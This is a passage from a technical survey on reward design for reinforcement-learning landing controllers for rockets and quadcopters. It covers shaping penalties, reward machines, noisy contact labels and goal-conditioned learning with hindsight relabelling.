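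The shaping affected how much fuel the flights used. From one starting state, an optimal-control program found a trajectory that used 250 kg of fuel, while the trained policy used 290 kg, or 16 percent more. The program treated the lander as a point, which makes its task easier, but a policy trained on the same simplified lander also used 290 kg. Gaudet and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the target velocity. Reducing speed exponentially is not the most fuel-efficient way to land. Potential-based shaping could not have changed the optimal policy in this way, but they never got it to work.

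### Progress toward the pad

The October 2026 far-range rocket study by Chowdhury and Joshi simulates a longer approach. The rocket starts about 1,100 units up and 1,000 to 1,500 units to the side of a pad with a radius of 16 units. It earns 0.08 for each unit of horizontal distance it closes, plus a bonus or penalty at touchdown. The crash penalty depends on speed, tilt and distance, so a policy that cannot land yet still gets a smaller penalty for a gentler crash.

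The progress reward looks like potential-based shaping, with a potential of −0.08 times the distance d. It lacks the factor γ, however, and the difference matters. Write d for the distance before a decision and d′ for the distance after it. With γ = 0.995,

$$0.08\,(d - d') = \underbrace{\gamma\,(-0.08\,d') + 0.08\,d}_{\text{potential-based}} \; - \; \underbrace{0.0004\,d'}_{\text{extra penalty}} .$$

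The rocket receives the extra penalty for being far from the pad. At 1,250 units, the penalty is 0.5 points per decision, more than 30 times the explicit time penalty of 0.015. The final potential is also not zero, so an episode that ends 100 units from the pad effectively loses another 8 points. Both departures change the task, though they do little harm here because a rocket has to reach the pad to succeed. To get the guarantee, an engineer has to include γ and set the terminal potential to zero.

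Early in the flight, the progress reward outweighs the landing bonus. In still air, the test flights lasted 985 decisions on average. Discounted to the start of a flight that long, the progress reward is worth about 20 points if the rocket closes the distance at a steady rate, while a landing bonus of 50 is worth less than 0.4.

Several step penalties keep the rocket from approaching too fast. One compares its descent speed with the speed from which it could still slow down at a moderate rate of braking:

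$$v_{max}(h) = \max\big(0.07,\; \sqrt{2 \cdot 0.0078\,h}\,\big),$$

where h is the height above the pad in units and speed is in units per frame. The assumed deceleration of 0.0078 is 60 percent of what the engine can achieve against gravity, so a rocket at the limit still has braking power in reserve. At a height of 100 units the limit is 1.25, and at 1 unit it is 0.12. A similar limit applies to horizontal speed.

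One of the step rewards is harder to justify. The rocket earns points for thrusting toward the pad and, at twice the weight, for thrusting against its own horizontal motion. These rewards are never negative, so they do not cancel when the rocket returns to an earlier state, as potential differences do. A rocket could keep collecting them by repeatedly speeding up and braking, like the circling cyclist. The trained rocket evidently did not do this, since it landed with an average of 69 percent of its fuel left.

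Out of 100,000 test landings, 99,980 met all four limits on position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and tilt. All 20 failures missed the pad. The final training stage had no step penalty for tilt, yet tilt averaged only 0.4° and never exceeded 10°. The reward alone therefore cannot explain the landings with large tilts in the wind study. Vertical speed was closest to its limit, at 70 percent on average.

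An earlier policy from the same group succeeded in 68.31 percent of the comparison episodes. The difference does not show how much the new reward helped, because Chowdhury and Joshi also changed the training stages, observations, available actions and discount factor. They propose training without the stages next, and testing several random seeds. The simulator had no wind, sensor noise or engine variation, so the 99.98 percent applies only to these ideal conditions.

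The older reward could reach hundreds of points per step. Chowdhury and Joshi believe that this made errors in the value function dominate the updates and prevented the policy from improving. They kept the new step rewards near 1 and multiplied the total by 0.1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can greatly affect training.

They also had to handle a reward that changes during training. The rocket learns to hover near the pad in the first stage and to land in the second, so the values learned in the first stage are wrong in the second. At the changeover, they started a new value function and trained it alone for 100,000 steps before updating the policy again. Its errors still rose sharply at first, then fell.

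### A penalty for losing the stopping margin

Shankar and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, use one shaping term whose effect they tested separately. Their quadcopter has to land on a deck that moves up and down with the waves. It can approach quickly as long as it has enough room to slow down. The *stopping margin* is the room left over:

$$h = (d - d_{min}) - \frac{v^2 - v_L^2}{2\,a} ,$$

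where d is the height above the deck, $d_{min}$ the height at contact, v the closing speed, $v_L$ the permitted touchdown speed and a the available braking. In flight, they set $v_L$ to 0.3 m/s and a to 0.7 m/s². At a closing speed of 0.8 m/s, the quadcopter needs 39 cm to slow to 0.3 m/s. If it is only 30 cm from contact, its margin is −9 cm.

The reward term penalises negative margins and ignores positive ones. Jiang and colleagues used a similar braking distance to end hopeless descents, whereas Shankar and colleagues let the flight continue with a penalty, so the policy can learn to recover from a descent that has become too fast. Because the term is never positive, a policy cannot accumulate reward from it by hovering. A descent whose margin never becomes negative has the same return with or without the term.

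Other step rewards encourage the quadcopter to stay above the centre of the deck and penalise tilt, yaw error and abrupt commands. A good touchdown earns a bonus, and an episode that ends without a touchdown brings a heavy penalty. The published formula multiplies the whole reward by the length of a time step, 0.05 seconds, which keeps the total of the step rewards roughly constant if the step length changes. But this also scales the touchdown bonus, so halving the step length would halve the bonus. An engineer should scale only the rewards that accumulate over time.

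To measure the effect of the margin penalty, Shankar and colleagues trained a second policy without it and kept everything else the same. Each policy made about 10,500 simulated touchdowns. The penalty reduced the median touchdown speed by 43 percent, from 0.077 to 0.044 m/s, and shifted the whole distribution toward lower speeds.

Landing performance also depended on what the value function received during training. This normally included the deck's height for the next 6 seconds, which the policy never has in flight. When Shankar and colleagues removed this forecast, the learned policy landed no better than a conventional controller. Even good reward shaping may therefore achieve little if the value function cannot predict how the deck will move.

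They then flew the complete policy 51 times above a platform that reproduced recorded ship motion over a range of 70 cm. All 51 flights ended on the deck.

| | Motion capture | Onboard camera |
|---|---|---|
| Landings | 31 | 20 |
| Thrust cut at 0.5 m/s or less | 30 | 19 |
| Landed on the first descent | 24 | 10 |
| Average speed at thrust cutoff | 0.29 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Average speed at contact | 0.53 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

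These flights are good evidence that a policy trained with step rewards can land on real hardware, but they do not isolate the effect of the margin penalty, because a safety filter monitored the same margin and sent the quadcopter back up to try again if it ran out. Without the filter, some of the later successes might have been hard landings. With the onboard camera, the estimate of vertical speed lagged by about half a second, and eight of the filter's ten interventions were mistaken because the true margin never ran out.

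The hardware speeds were also several times higher than the simulated median. The two are not directly comparable, because the simulated speed was measured one step before contact and the real quadcopter fell without power for the last 6 or 7 cm. But even when its thrust cut off, the real quadcopter was closing at more than six times the simulated median. A gain of 0.03 m/s in simulation is small compared with that difference, and Shankar and colleagues did not fly the policy trained without the penalty.

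### Should a landing reward have intermediate terms?

Jiang and colleagues advise against any reward before the end of the episode, because intermediate rewards change the task. Following Gaudet and colleagues' target velocity uses extra fuel, which supports this reasoning, but the advice is too strict as a general rule. In theory, potential-based shaping with a zero terminal potential doesn't change the task, and the margin penalty improved landings in a direct comparison.

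The success rates don't show whether rewards during the descent work better than a terminal reward, because the two studies differ in other ways. Jiang and colleagues reached 97 percent with a terminal reward and a guide controller, in a detailed rocket model with strict limits. Chowdhury and Joshi reached 99.98 percent with rewards throughout the flight, but in a simplified simulator with still air. They had no guide controller, and progress rewards helped to make up for that.

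The controlled comparisons are more informative, though each covers only one kind of step reward. Rewarding the LandSpace rocket for following trajectories from a controller that usually failed gave poor results, while penalising a quadcopter for approaching too fast to stop gave better ones. The trajectory reward steers the rocket toward a particular flight, which may be a bad one, whereas the speed penalty discourages a mistake that nearly every good landing avoids.

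An engineer with a reliable guide controller can reasonably start with a terminal reward alone. Without such a controller, the safer step rewards are penalties that stay at zero throughout a good descent and differences in a potential function. Rewards for making progress or pointing the engine the right way may still be necessary over long distances. If so, the engineer can then reduce or remove those rewards, train a second policy starting from the first, and keep whichever policy has the higher joint success rate.

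## Using a reward machine to track the landing

Most of the rewards described so far depend only on the current step. A reward for a rule such as "fly through a gate above the pad, then land" must also depend on what happened earlier. A *reward machine* is a small finite-state machine that keeps track of this history. It changes state when certain events occur, and its state helps determine the reward. It adds little to a plain terminal reward when the touchdown condition is ordinary, and a badly built machine can count a crash as a success.

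### A machine for one landing

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, revised a definition that they had first published in 2018. A machine has a finite set of states. One is the starting state, and some may end the episode. At each step, a *labelling function* L takes the vehicle's state before the step, the action and the state afterwards, and returns the events that occurred. These events, called *labels*, are statements that are either true or false, such as "contact". With $u_t$ for the machine's state and $\ell_t$ for the set of true labels,

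$$\ell_t = L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \ell_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \ell_t).$$

The function $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward. In the paper's main example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 if the machine has already registered the coffee and 0 otherwise, even though the robot is in the same place in both cases.

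A landing needs two labels. "Contact" is true on the step when the vehicle first touches the surface. "Within limits" is true if the worst normalised error is at most 1, judged just before impact on the contact step and at the end of any other step. Because L receives the states on both sides of the step, it can interpolate to the moment of contact. The machine starts in the state "airborne" and has four possible transitions:

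| Machine state | Contact | Within limits | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne | No | No | Airborne | 0 |
| Airborne | No | Yes | Airborne | 0 |
| Airborne | Yes | No | Landed outside limits | 0 |
| Airborne | Yes | Yes | Landed within limits | 1 |

Both landed states end the episode, so no transitions lead out of them. If the simulator stops for another reason, such as a time limit, the machine is still in "airborne" and the episode has received no reward. The machine still enforces the joint condition because one transition tests contact and all the limits on the same step.

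### Why a checklist fails

A designer might instead treat the limits as a series of subgoals: reach the right position, then the right speed, then the right tilt, then touch down. The machine records one subgoal at a time and gives a reward of 1 for contact once it has recorded the other three. The table shows both machines run at one step per second on the earlier descent that met each limit at some point but never all three at once.

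| Time to contact (s) | True labels | Correct machine | Checklist machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Speed, tilt | Airborne | Nothing ticked |
| 4 | Speed, tilt | Airborne | Nothing ticked |
| 3 | Position, speed | Airborne | Position ticked |
| 2 | Position, speed | Airborne | Position and speed ticked |
| 1 | Position, tilt | Airborne | All three ticked |
| 0 | Position, tilt, contact | Landed outside limits, reward 0 | Success, reward 1 |

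The lander hits the ground at 1.8 m/s, nearly twice the limit, and the checklist machine still gives the full reward. This reward doesn't train a policy to stay slow after the machine has marked the speed condition as met. With a discount factor below 1, reaching the ground sooner even increases the policy's return.

The checklist also rejects some good landings. If a lander brings everything within limits only at contact, all four labels become true on the same step, but the machine can tick only the first item before the episode ends. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows how to handle simultaneous events. Its machine for visiting places A, B, C and D in order has extra transitions for maps where A and B, or C and D, share a location. Similar transitions would let the checklist accept the good landing, but it would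 still accept the bad landing.

Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, makes the difference precise. The symbol ◇ means "eventually". With p for "contact" and q for "descent speed within its limit", the two requirements are

$$\Diamond(p \wedge q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q .$$

The first formula requires both conditions to be true at the same moment, while the second requires only that each be true at some moment. Any descent that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but the descent in the table satisfies only the second. The checklist adds a required order to the second formula, but still doesn't require the conditions to be true at the same moment.

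Even the first formula is too weak if the simulation continues after contact. A lander that hits at 3 m/s, bounces and touches down again at 0.5 m/s eventually has contact at an acceptable speed. The requirement should be that no contact occurs until one that is within limits:

$$\neg p \;\, \mathsf{U} \;\, (p \wedge q),$$

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The correct machine enforces this because a bad first contact ends the episode.

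Engineers can translate a formal specification into a reward machine instead of building one by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe methods and a software tool for doing this from several formal languages, including forms of temporal logic. If the formula is wrong, the machine will be wrong even when the translation is correct, so testing it on a few hand-written descents before training is worthwhile.

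*Skill Machines* (2022) uses tasks written in temporal logic and assumes a deterministic environment, so that the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Wind would violate this assumption. The landing machine does not need the assumption if γ = 1, because its expected return then equals the probability of success whether or not the environment is random.

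### When history matters

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. Their definition does not count terminal states, so the landing machine has one state. A terminal reward that tests contact and the limits directly is equivalent and takes one line of code.

The machine becomes useful when success depends on more than one moment. *PyFlyt* (2023), a set of flight simulations for reinforcement learning, includes a rocket that drops from 450 m toward a pad 4 m wide. The landing counts as successful if the rocket touches the pad at less than 1 m/s and then comes to an upright halt. The final state does not reveal the speed on arrival, but one more machine state can preserve the result of the first contact:

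| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne | No contact | Airborne | 0 |
| Airborne | First contact, within limits | Settling | 0 |
| Airborne | First contact, outside limits | Failed | 0 |
| Settling | Still moving | Settling | 0 |
| Settling | At rest and upright | Landed | 1 |
| Settling | Tipped over | Failed | 0 |

The designer has to decide what happens after a bounce. As written, the machine does not check the speed of a second impact. Another transition could send the rocket from "settling" to "failed" if any later contact exceeds the limits.

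Requiring the lander to pass through a gate above the pad also takes memory. The machine starts in "approaching" and moves to "cleared" when the lander passes through the gate. Contact within limits then earns 1, and contact before passing the gate earns nothing. The policy must receive the machine state as an input, because at the same height and speed the lander may have to fly to the gate or descend to the pad.

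A reward machine can change state when it gives a reward, so it can also give that reward only once. In the boat-landing reward of Li and colleagues, the touchdown term applies whenever the drone is close to the deck. If a machine gave this term on one transition and then moved to a state without it, the drone could not collect it repeatedly by hovering. The transition should occur at contact, because a reward given on entry to the zone near the deck would be based on the drone's speed half a metre before contact.

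A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can count only to a fixed number. Chowdhury and Joshi require the rocket to hold its hover for 15 decisions in a row. To track this, a reward machine would need 15 states before the final one and would return to the first whenever the rocket drifted out of tolerance. A counter variable added to the state would do the same with less clutter, and a flag could likewise record whether the rocket has passed the gate. An engineer can therefore do without the formal machine in simple cases. The machine's main advantage is that a learning algorithm can read and use its rules.

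### How learning algorithms use the machine

The simplest method adds the machine state to the policy's input and trains with any standard algorithm. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline because every combination of vehicle state and machine state becomes a separate state of the learning problem. The reward then depends only on the current combined state, the action and the next state, as standard algorithms require.

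The second method, counterfactual experience, computes what each step would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose a lander misses the gate but touches down perfectly, so the real episode earns nothing. The same last step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in "cleared", so the algorithm stores that version as well. It can therefore learn to land before it has ever found the gate. The extra data are valid because the machine state does not affect the physics.

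This method requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. PPO, which Jiang and colleagues used for the LandSpace rocket, learns from recent actions of its own policy and cannot use the extra data directly. The plain landing machine produces no extra data, because a step can start only from the "airborne" state.

The third method trains a separate policy for each transition between machine states and another policy to choose among them. Each transition policy is trained to complete its own transition as soon as possible, so a lander could pass through the gate too fast to brake in the height that remains.

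Toro Icarte and colleagues observed a similar problem with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. In the first of two tasks, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 per lap. Averaged over 20 runs, it completed 9 laps with counterfactual experience and about 6 with separate policies. It learned to slow down before each turning point with counterfactual experience, but arrived at full speed and overran with separate policies. The baseline was no better than random after 30 million steps.

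The second task was a one-way run past four intermediate points, with the reward of 1,000 given only at the end. Separate policies worked best, and the robot arrived in fewer than 90 steps. With counterfactual experience, it took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable. Relabelling a step helps only if the step would have been rewarded in another machine state, and a robot that never gets near the finish produces no such steps. A gated landing has the same weakness, because counterfactual experience contains no successes if the policy never touches down within limits. A reward machine therefore does not replace a guide controller or an easier starting state.

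The extra data also take time to process. When one network had to learn ten tasks in a simulated box of moving balls, training took about 23 hours with counterfactual experience and 3 hours without. For a single task, the difference was small.

The fourth method calculates a potential for each machine state and uses changes in potential as shaping rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision problem, find the highest return available from each state, and use the negative of that return as the potential. Terminal states have a potential of zero.

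For the plain landing machine, the highest return from "airborne" is 1, so its potential is −1. With γ = 0.995, shaping adds 0.005 at each step in the air and an extra 1 at the final step, whether the vehicle lands well or crashes. The discounted sum of these shaping rewards over a complete episode is always exactly 1. The shaping cannot guide the descent because the machine stays in one state until the end.

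The gate helps little. The potentials are −0.995 before it and −1 after it, so the lander gets a shaping reward of zero for the step through the gate. For each later step, it gets 0.005 instead of 0.004975. It still gets nearly 1 on the last step of a crash. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this fault in the office task, where the agent gets 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. In their experiments, shaping usually helped on grids but not in the continuous tasks, which are closer to landing.

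Parac and colleagues use a potential that rises by 1 for each transition closer to success, so passing the gate would earn about 1. In their office task, this shaping sped up learning, although final performance was similar without it. However, their published potential is highest in the success state and extremely low in the failure state. Setting both values to zero would restore the standard guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and would keep the reward for passing the gate.

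### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

A landing at 1.2 times the limit and one at 100 times the limit have the same labels, so the landing machine gives no credit for a near miss.

The general form of the reward machine avoids this. Its state selects a formula instead of a fixed number, and that formula can use the full state of the vehicle. In the "airborne" state, the formula could give Jiang and colleagues' graded reward on contact and zero otherwise. However, the shaping method of Toro Icarte and colleagues works only for machines that return fixed numbers.

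Chowdhury and Joshi separate the success label from the graded reward without using a reward machine, since tilt affects their reward but not their label. This lets the engineer adjust the reward without changing the definition of success, which is useful as long as the label includes every limit that matters.

### False labels and false rewards

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the labels are always correct. A simulator can nearly meet this assumption by computing them from the true state. Labels from real sensors are sometimes wrong, which matters if training takes place on hardware or if the policy needs the machine state in flight. The policy doesn't need that state with the plain landing machine, where it is always "airborne" until touchdown, but does with a gated landing.

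Suppose a contact detector gives the right answer on 99 percent of steps, with independent errors, and a descent takes 300 steps. On a step when the detector reports contact, the probability that the lander has really touched down is

$$\frac{0.99 \cdot \frac{1}{300}}{0.99 \cdot \frac{1}{300} + 0.01 \cdot \frac{299}{300}} \approx 0.25 ,$$

if nothing else is known. Three reports in four are false, because there are 299 chances for a false alarm and only one real contact. Parac and colleagues make the same calculation for the coffee robot. Two of its 108 squares have coffee, so a report from a detector that is 99 percent accurate is right about 65 percent of the time.

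A false contact signal high above the ground would usually end the episode as a failed landing. Just above the pad it could do more harm, because a lander hovering with every other quantity within limits would receive the full reward. With a 1 percent chance of a false contact at each step, the chance of having received the reward after 100 steps of hovering is 63 percent. A policy that often fails at the real touchdown could learn to hover until the detector falsely reports contact. A false speed label can likewise give a hard landing the full reward.

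Parac and colleagues replace the single machine state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Each uncertain label shifts some of this probability between states, and the reward is the resulting rise in the probability of success minus any rise in the probability of failure. The policy receives the belief as an input. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine from episodes with noisy labels.

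Prob-IRM was tested with sensor reports that were right 100, 90 or 80 percent of the time. In most of these tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. On the coffee task, Prob-IRM did as well as a policy with a correct hand-written reward machine at all three levels, though it took longer to learn. A method that ignored the noise did well with perfect reports but much worse with noisy ones. On the harder task of visiting four places in order, Prob-IRM's performance fell at 80 percent because of one difficult set of maps, while the method that ignored the noise did not converge at either noisy level. Recurrent PPO, which uses a neural network's memory instead of a reward machine, did not solve any of the office tasks reliably.

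Even the noisiest of these settings would require a very accurate contact detector. For 80 percent of its reports of contact to be right over a 300-step descent, the detector would have to be correct on 99.92 percent of steps.

Beliefs can also accumulate errors. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy in the coffee task, the hand-written machine did worse than the learned one. A little more probability moved to the success state at every step, and their software ends an episode once the terminal states hold at least half the probability. With the contact detector above, each false alarm would move a quarter of the remaining probability out of "airborne". Three false alarms would end the episode, and more than half of all descents would have at least three before touchdown. Using altitude as well could prevent this, since the probability of contact at 1,000 m is zero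 whatever the detector reports.

The method assumes that each label's error is independent of the others, but a lander's position and speed labels usually come from the same navigation software, so their errors may occur together. If contact and three limits each have a probability of 0.9, their joint probability is 0.66 under independence, but without it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. The method also assumes that the algorithm knows with certainty whether an episode ended in success. On hardware, someone would have to establish this with a separate measurement, such as motion capture.

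Noise can also affect the reward itself. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, extend work from 2022 in which each transition gives a random reward instead of a fixed one. They prove that two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policy, so an algorithm only has to learn the averages. Methods designed for exact rewards may find no machine that fits the data, or build a very large one that reproduces the noise. The new method needs a known limit on the noise and still assumes correct labels, so it could handle an imprecise score for a touchdown but not a false report of one.

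When nobody can write the labelling function, for example because the only input is a camera image, software may be able to learn it. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) train a network to recognise the labels from images and rewards, given the rules of the task. They warn that several meanings of the labels may fit the same data. The landing rule has this problem because it treats position and speed alike. A network could swap the two labels and still predict every success correctly, but an engineer who used those labels to diagnose failed landings would draw the wrong conclusions.

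None of these reward-machine experiments tests a touchdown condition. Their tasks include making deliveries on a grid, touching moving balls and making a simulated robot run. The landing studies described earlier define their rewards with formulas instead. The rocket in *PyFlyt* would be a suitable first test because its success condition already requires remembering the contact speed. The most informative experiment would compare a reward machine with a single stored flag, using the same reward and learning algorithm for both.

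## Making the touchdown state a goal given to the policy

A policy that never touches down within limits has no successes to learn from, even with a reward machine. Goal-conditioned learning can turn failed landings into useful examples. The policy receives the target state as an extra input, so one network learns to reach many targets, and a landing that misses one target may reach another. Whether this produces good landings depends on which quantities the target includes and what counts as reaching it.

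### A goal, a map and a tolerance

Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, give a compact definition. The policy chooses an action from the current state s and a goal g. A function φ, the map, picks out of the full state the quantities that the goal specifies. The reward is

$$r(s, g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert \varphi(s) - g \rVert^2 < \delta, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

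The threshold δ applies to the squared distance, so a tolerance of 5 m requires δ = 25.

In the best-known experiments with such rewards, *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The state included the object's velocity and rotation, but the map kept only its three position coordinates, so a box in the right place met the goal whichever way it was facing.

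### What the goal contains

If the map from a lander's state to its goal keeps only position, a crash at 60 m/s in the centre of the pad meets the goal. More training cannot correct this, because a crash and a soft landing at the same spot get the same reward. To express the touchdown condition, the map has to keep position, velocity, attitude, rotation rate and contact.

Contact is either true or false, so it has to match the goal exactly. Height is a poor substitute for contact because, with a tolerance of 10 cm, a lander hovering 5 cm above the pad would meet the goal. The velocity must be taken just before impact, as in any test of the touchdown condition.

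The formula above combines all the quantities into one distance, which causes trouble when they have different units. Suppose the limits are 5 m from the target, a descent speed of 1 m/s and a tilt of 3°. The table compares three ways of combining the errors.

| | Landing A | Landing B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | 1 m | 4 m |
| Descent speed | 4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Tilt | 1° | 2.4° |
| Touchdown condition | Fail | Success |
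| Straight-line distance, raw numbers | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Straight-line distance, normalised errors | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Worst normalised error | 4.0 | 0.8 |

With raw numbers, any threshold that accepts B also accepts A, which hits the ground at four times the permitted speed. The result also depends on the units. In radians, a tilt of 90° adds only 1.57, so a rocket lying on its side at the centre of the pad would pass at a threshold of 5.

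Dividing each error by its tolerance ranks A and B correctly, but a threshold of 1 still rejects B. The straight-line distance is never smaller than the largest error, so this test never accepts a bad landing, but it rejects many good ones, and more of them as the number of quantities grows. The LandSpace rocket of Jiang and colleagues has nine limits besides mass. If its errors were spread evenly and independently within those limits, every landing would be good, but only about 0.6 percent would have a straight-line distance below 1. Raising the threshold to 3 would accept them all, but it would also accept an otherwise perfect landing at 3 m/s.

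The worst normalised error avoids both mistakes and can simply replace the distance in the reward formula.

### Relabelling a hard landing

A goal-conditioned reward is still almost always −1 for an untrained policy. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight relabelling, which relies on the goal affecting the policy's actions but not how the vehicle responds to them. A recorded flight therefore remains valid data if the software changes the goal afterwards.

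Suppose the goal is to touch down at 0 m/s, with a tolerance of 1 m/s, and the lander hits the pad at 8 m/s. Relabelling then works as follows:

1. The software stores every step of the descent with the original goal and its reward, which is −1 throughout.
2. It applies the map to the final state, which gives "contact at 8 m/s" along with the position, attitude and rotation rate at impact.
3. It stores every step a second time with this result as the goal, and recalculates the rewards.
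4. The learning algorithm trains on a mixture of both versions.

For a lander braking at 8 m/s² with steps of 0.2 seconds, the last three steps of a 300-step descent look like this:

| Step | Descent speed (m/s) | Contact | Reward, goal of 0 m/s | Reward, goal of 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 11.2 | No | −1 | −1 |
| 299 | 9.6 | No | −1 | −1 |
| 300 | 8.0 | Yes | −1 | 0 |

The crash now counts as a successful example of touching down at 8 m/s. The method needs an off-policy algorithm, as counterfactual experience in a reward machine does, so it does not work directly with PPO.

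The learning algorithm solved none of the three robot arm tasks without relabelling and solved all three almost perfectly with it. Relabelling also helped when every episode had the same goal, but the arm learned faster when the goals varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recommend training on several goals even if only one matters. For a lander, this would mean giving the policy a range of target touchdown speeds and positions in the simulator.

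Relabelled crashes teach the policy how its actions affect the speed at impact. If it lands at 8 m/s, then 6, then 4, it may learn the pattern and extend it toward zero. But it has to extrapolate until an episode ends softly, and small errors matter much more near zero speed.

Consider a lander descending at 40 m/s that makes a single decision, when to start braking at 8 m/s². If it starts at height h, its speed at contact is

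$$v = \sqrt{40^2 - 2 \cdot 8\,h} .$$

Starting at 96 m gives a touchdown at 8 m/s, and any start in the 2 m window between 94.9 and 96.9 m gives a speed within 1 m/s of that. To touch down at 1 m/s or less, the lander has to start between 99.94 and 100 m, a window of about 6 cm. If it starts higher, it stops above the ground. A real policy can adjust its thrust on the way down, which makes the task easier, but chance will still produce far more landings near 8 m/s than near zero.

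Value estimates tend to be worst for outcomes that rarely occur. In *ViSA*, Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) examine another method that uses visited states as goals. They find that it estimates values accurately only for a limited set of goals, because states that are hard to reach seldom appear in the data. They add more samples from later in the same episodes and report better estimates for rarely visited goals in simulated and real robot tasks. For landing, this could make better use of a few soft touchdowns, but it could not produce one if no episode contained any.

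Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by drawing four or eight replacement goals for each step from states that occurred later in the same episode. This was the only strategy that solved the sliding task almost perfectly. In a 300-step descent, however, the lander is still in the air in nearly all later states. If every later state is equally likely to be drawn, only about 2 percent of the replacement goals are touchdowns. The lander may learn to fly from the other 98 percent, but a designer who wants more touchdown examples would need to draw the final state more often.

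Relabelling can also discard information. In goal-conditioned supervised learning, the policy imitates its own past flights under their new goals. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, point out that this policy never learns that a flight missed its original goal. A lander trained this way would copy its 8 m/s landing as a good example of an 8 m/s landing, and nothing would discourage the same actions when the goal was 0 m/s. Their method also scores each flight against the original goal, using a learned estimate of how close the final state came to it. A landing engineer doesn't need to learn this estimate, because the worst normalised error already measures the miss. The criticism applies less to the original form of hindsight relabelling, because it also keeps each step with its original goal and its reward of −1.

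### Three meanings of reaching a goal

"Reaching a goal" can mean passing through it, being there when the episode ends, or spending time there. Andrychowicz and colleagues use all three. In their bit-flipping puzzle, an episode succeeds if the right pattern appears at any moment. In their robot tasks, an episode succeeds if the object is near its target at the end. But the training reward in the robot tasks is −1 for every step the object is away from the target, so the return depends on how long the object spends near the target.

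The differences matter for a lander. Suppose its goal is to be within 5 m horizontally of the pad's centre, at any speed and with or without contact.

| Flight | Passes through | There at the end | Steps spent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the pad and lands 40 m beyond it | Yes | No | 8 |
| Crashes on the pad | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Lands gently on the pad | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| Hovers over the pad until time runs out | Yes | Yes | 200 |

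The first meaning accepts all four flights. The second rejects only the first flight, and the third ranks hovering above landing.

Some recent methods build the third meaning into the value function. Nakamura and colleagues define the value of an action as the discounted share of future time that the system spends at the goal:

$$Q(s, a, g) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = g \mid s, a) .$$

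For continuous quantities, P is a probability density, or the probability of being within tolerance. With γ = 0.99, a system that is at the goal only on step 100 has a value of 0.0037, while one that arrives on step 100 and stays there forever has a value of 0.37.

Yang and Pajarinen contrast this with another reading, in which the value measures the number of steps needed to reach the goal. That reading assumes the episode ends on arrival, so staying at the goal earns nothing. The two readings can lead to different behaviour. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025) trained a cart to balance a pole while moving to a given position, with a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. Because arrival did not end the episode, the best strategy was to slow down and stop there. When the cart had to pass through several positions in sequence, it took longer than necessary because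 it slowed down before each one.

A goal that specifies only position can still produce gentle arrivals if the policy is rewarded for the time an object spends at the goal position, because the object must stop to stay there. But when touchdown ends the episode, a lander is on the ground for only one step, so a crash earns as much reward as a soft landing unless the goal includes speed.

If the goal includes contact and all the limits, ending the episode at touchdown makes the three meanings agree, because the lander can be in the required state only on the last step. Only one term in the formula can then be more than zero, and the expected value from the start is (1 − γ) times the discounted return of a success-only reward. For this one goal, goal-conditioned learning therefore has the same objective as rewarding only a successful touchdown. Its potential advantage is the extra training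 data from other goals.

The equivalence holds for a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, but not for a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Like other negative step rewards, the latter favours an early crash, because ending the episode stops the penalties. The robot arm did not have this problem, since dropping or misplacing an object did not shorten the episode. For a lander, a designer can use rewards of 1 and 0, or keep subtracting 1 per step after a crash until a fixed deadline.

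### Arriving in the wrong configuration

A goal that leaves out speed or direction can also cause failure later in the flight. Serris and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that moves through a maze at constant speed and can only steer. A planner gives the car a series of positions to pass through, and each counts as reached whichever way the car is facing. If the car hits a wall, it gets stuck.

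| Goals given to the policy | Result on five test destinations |
|---|---|
| Next position only | Levels off at 20 percent success |
| Final destination only | Reaches slightly more than half |
| Next position and final destination | Reaches all |
| Next two positions | Reaches all |

The policy that was given only its next position reached it as fast as possible, and sometimes arrived at an angle from which it could no longer turn into the next corridor. In one recorded run, its estimated value rose toward 1 as the policy approached a position, then fell to 0 when it switched to the next one. The policies with two goals received a reward for reaching each, so they learned to arrive facing a useful direction.

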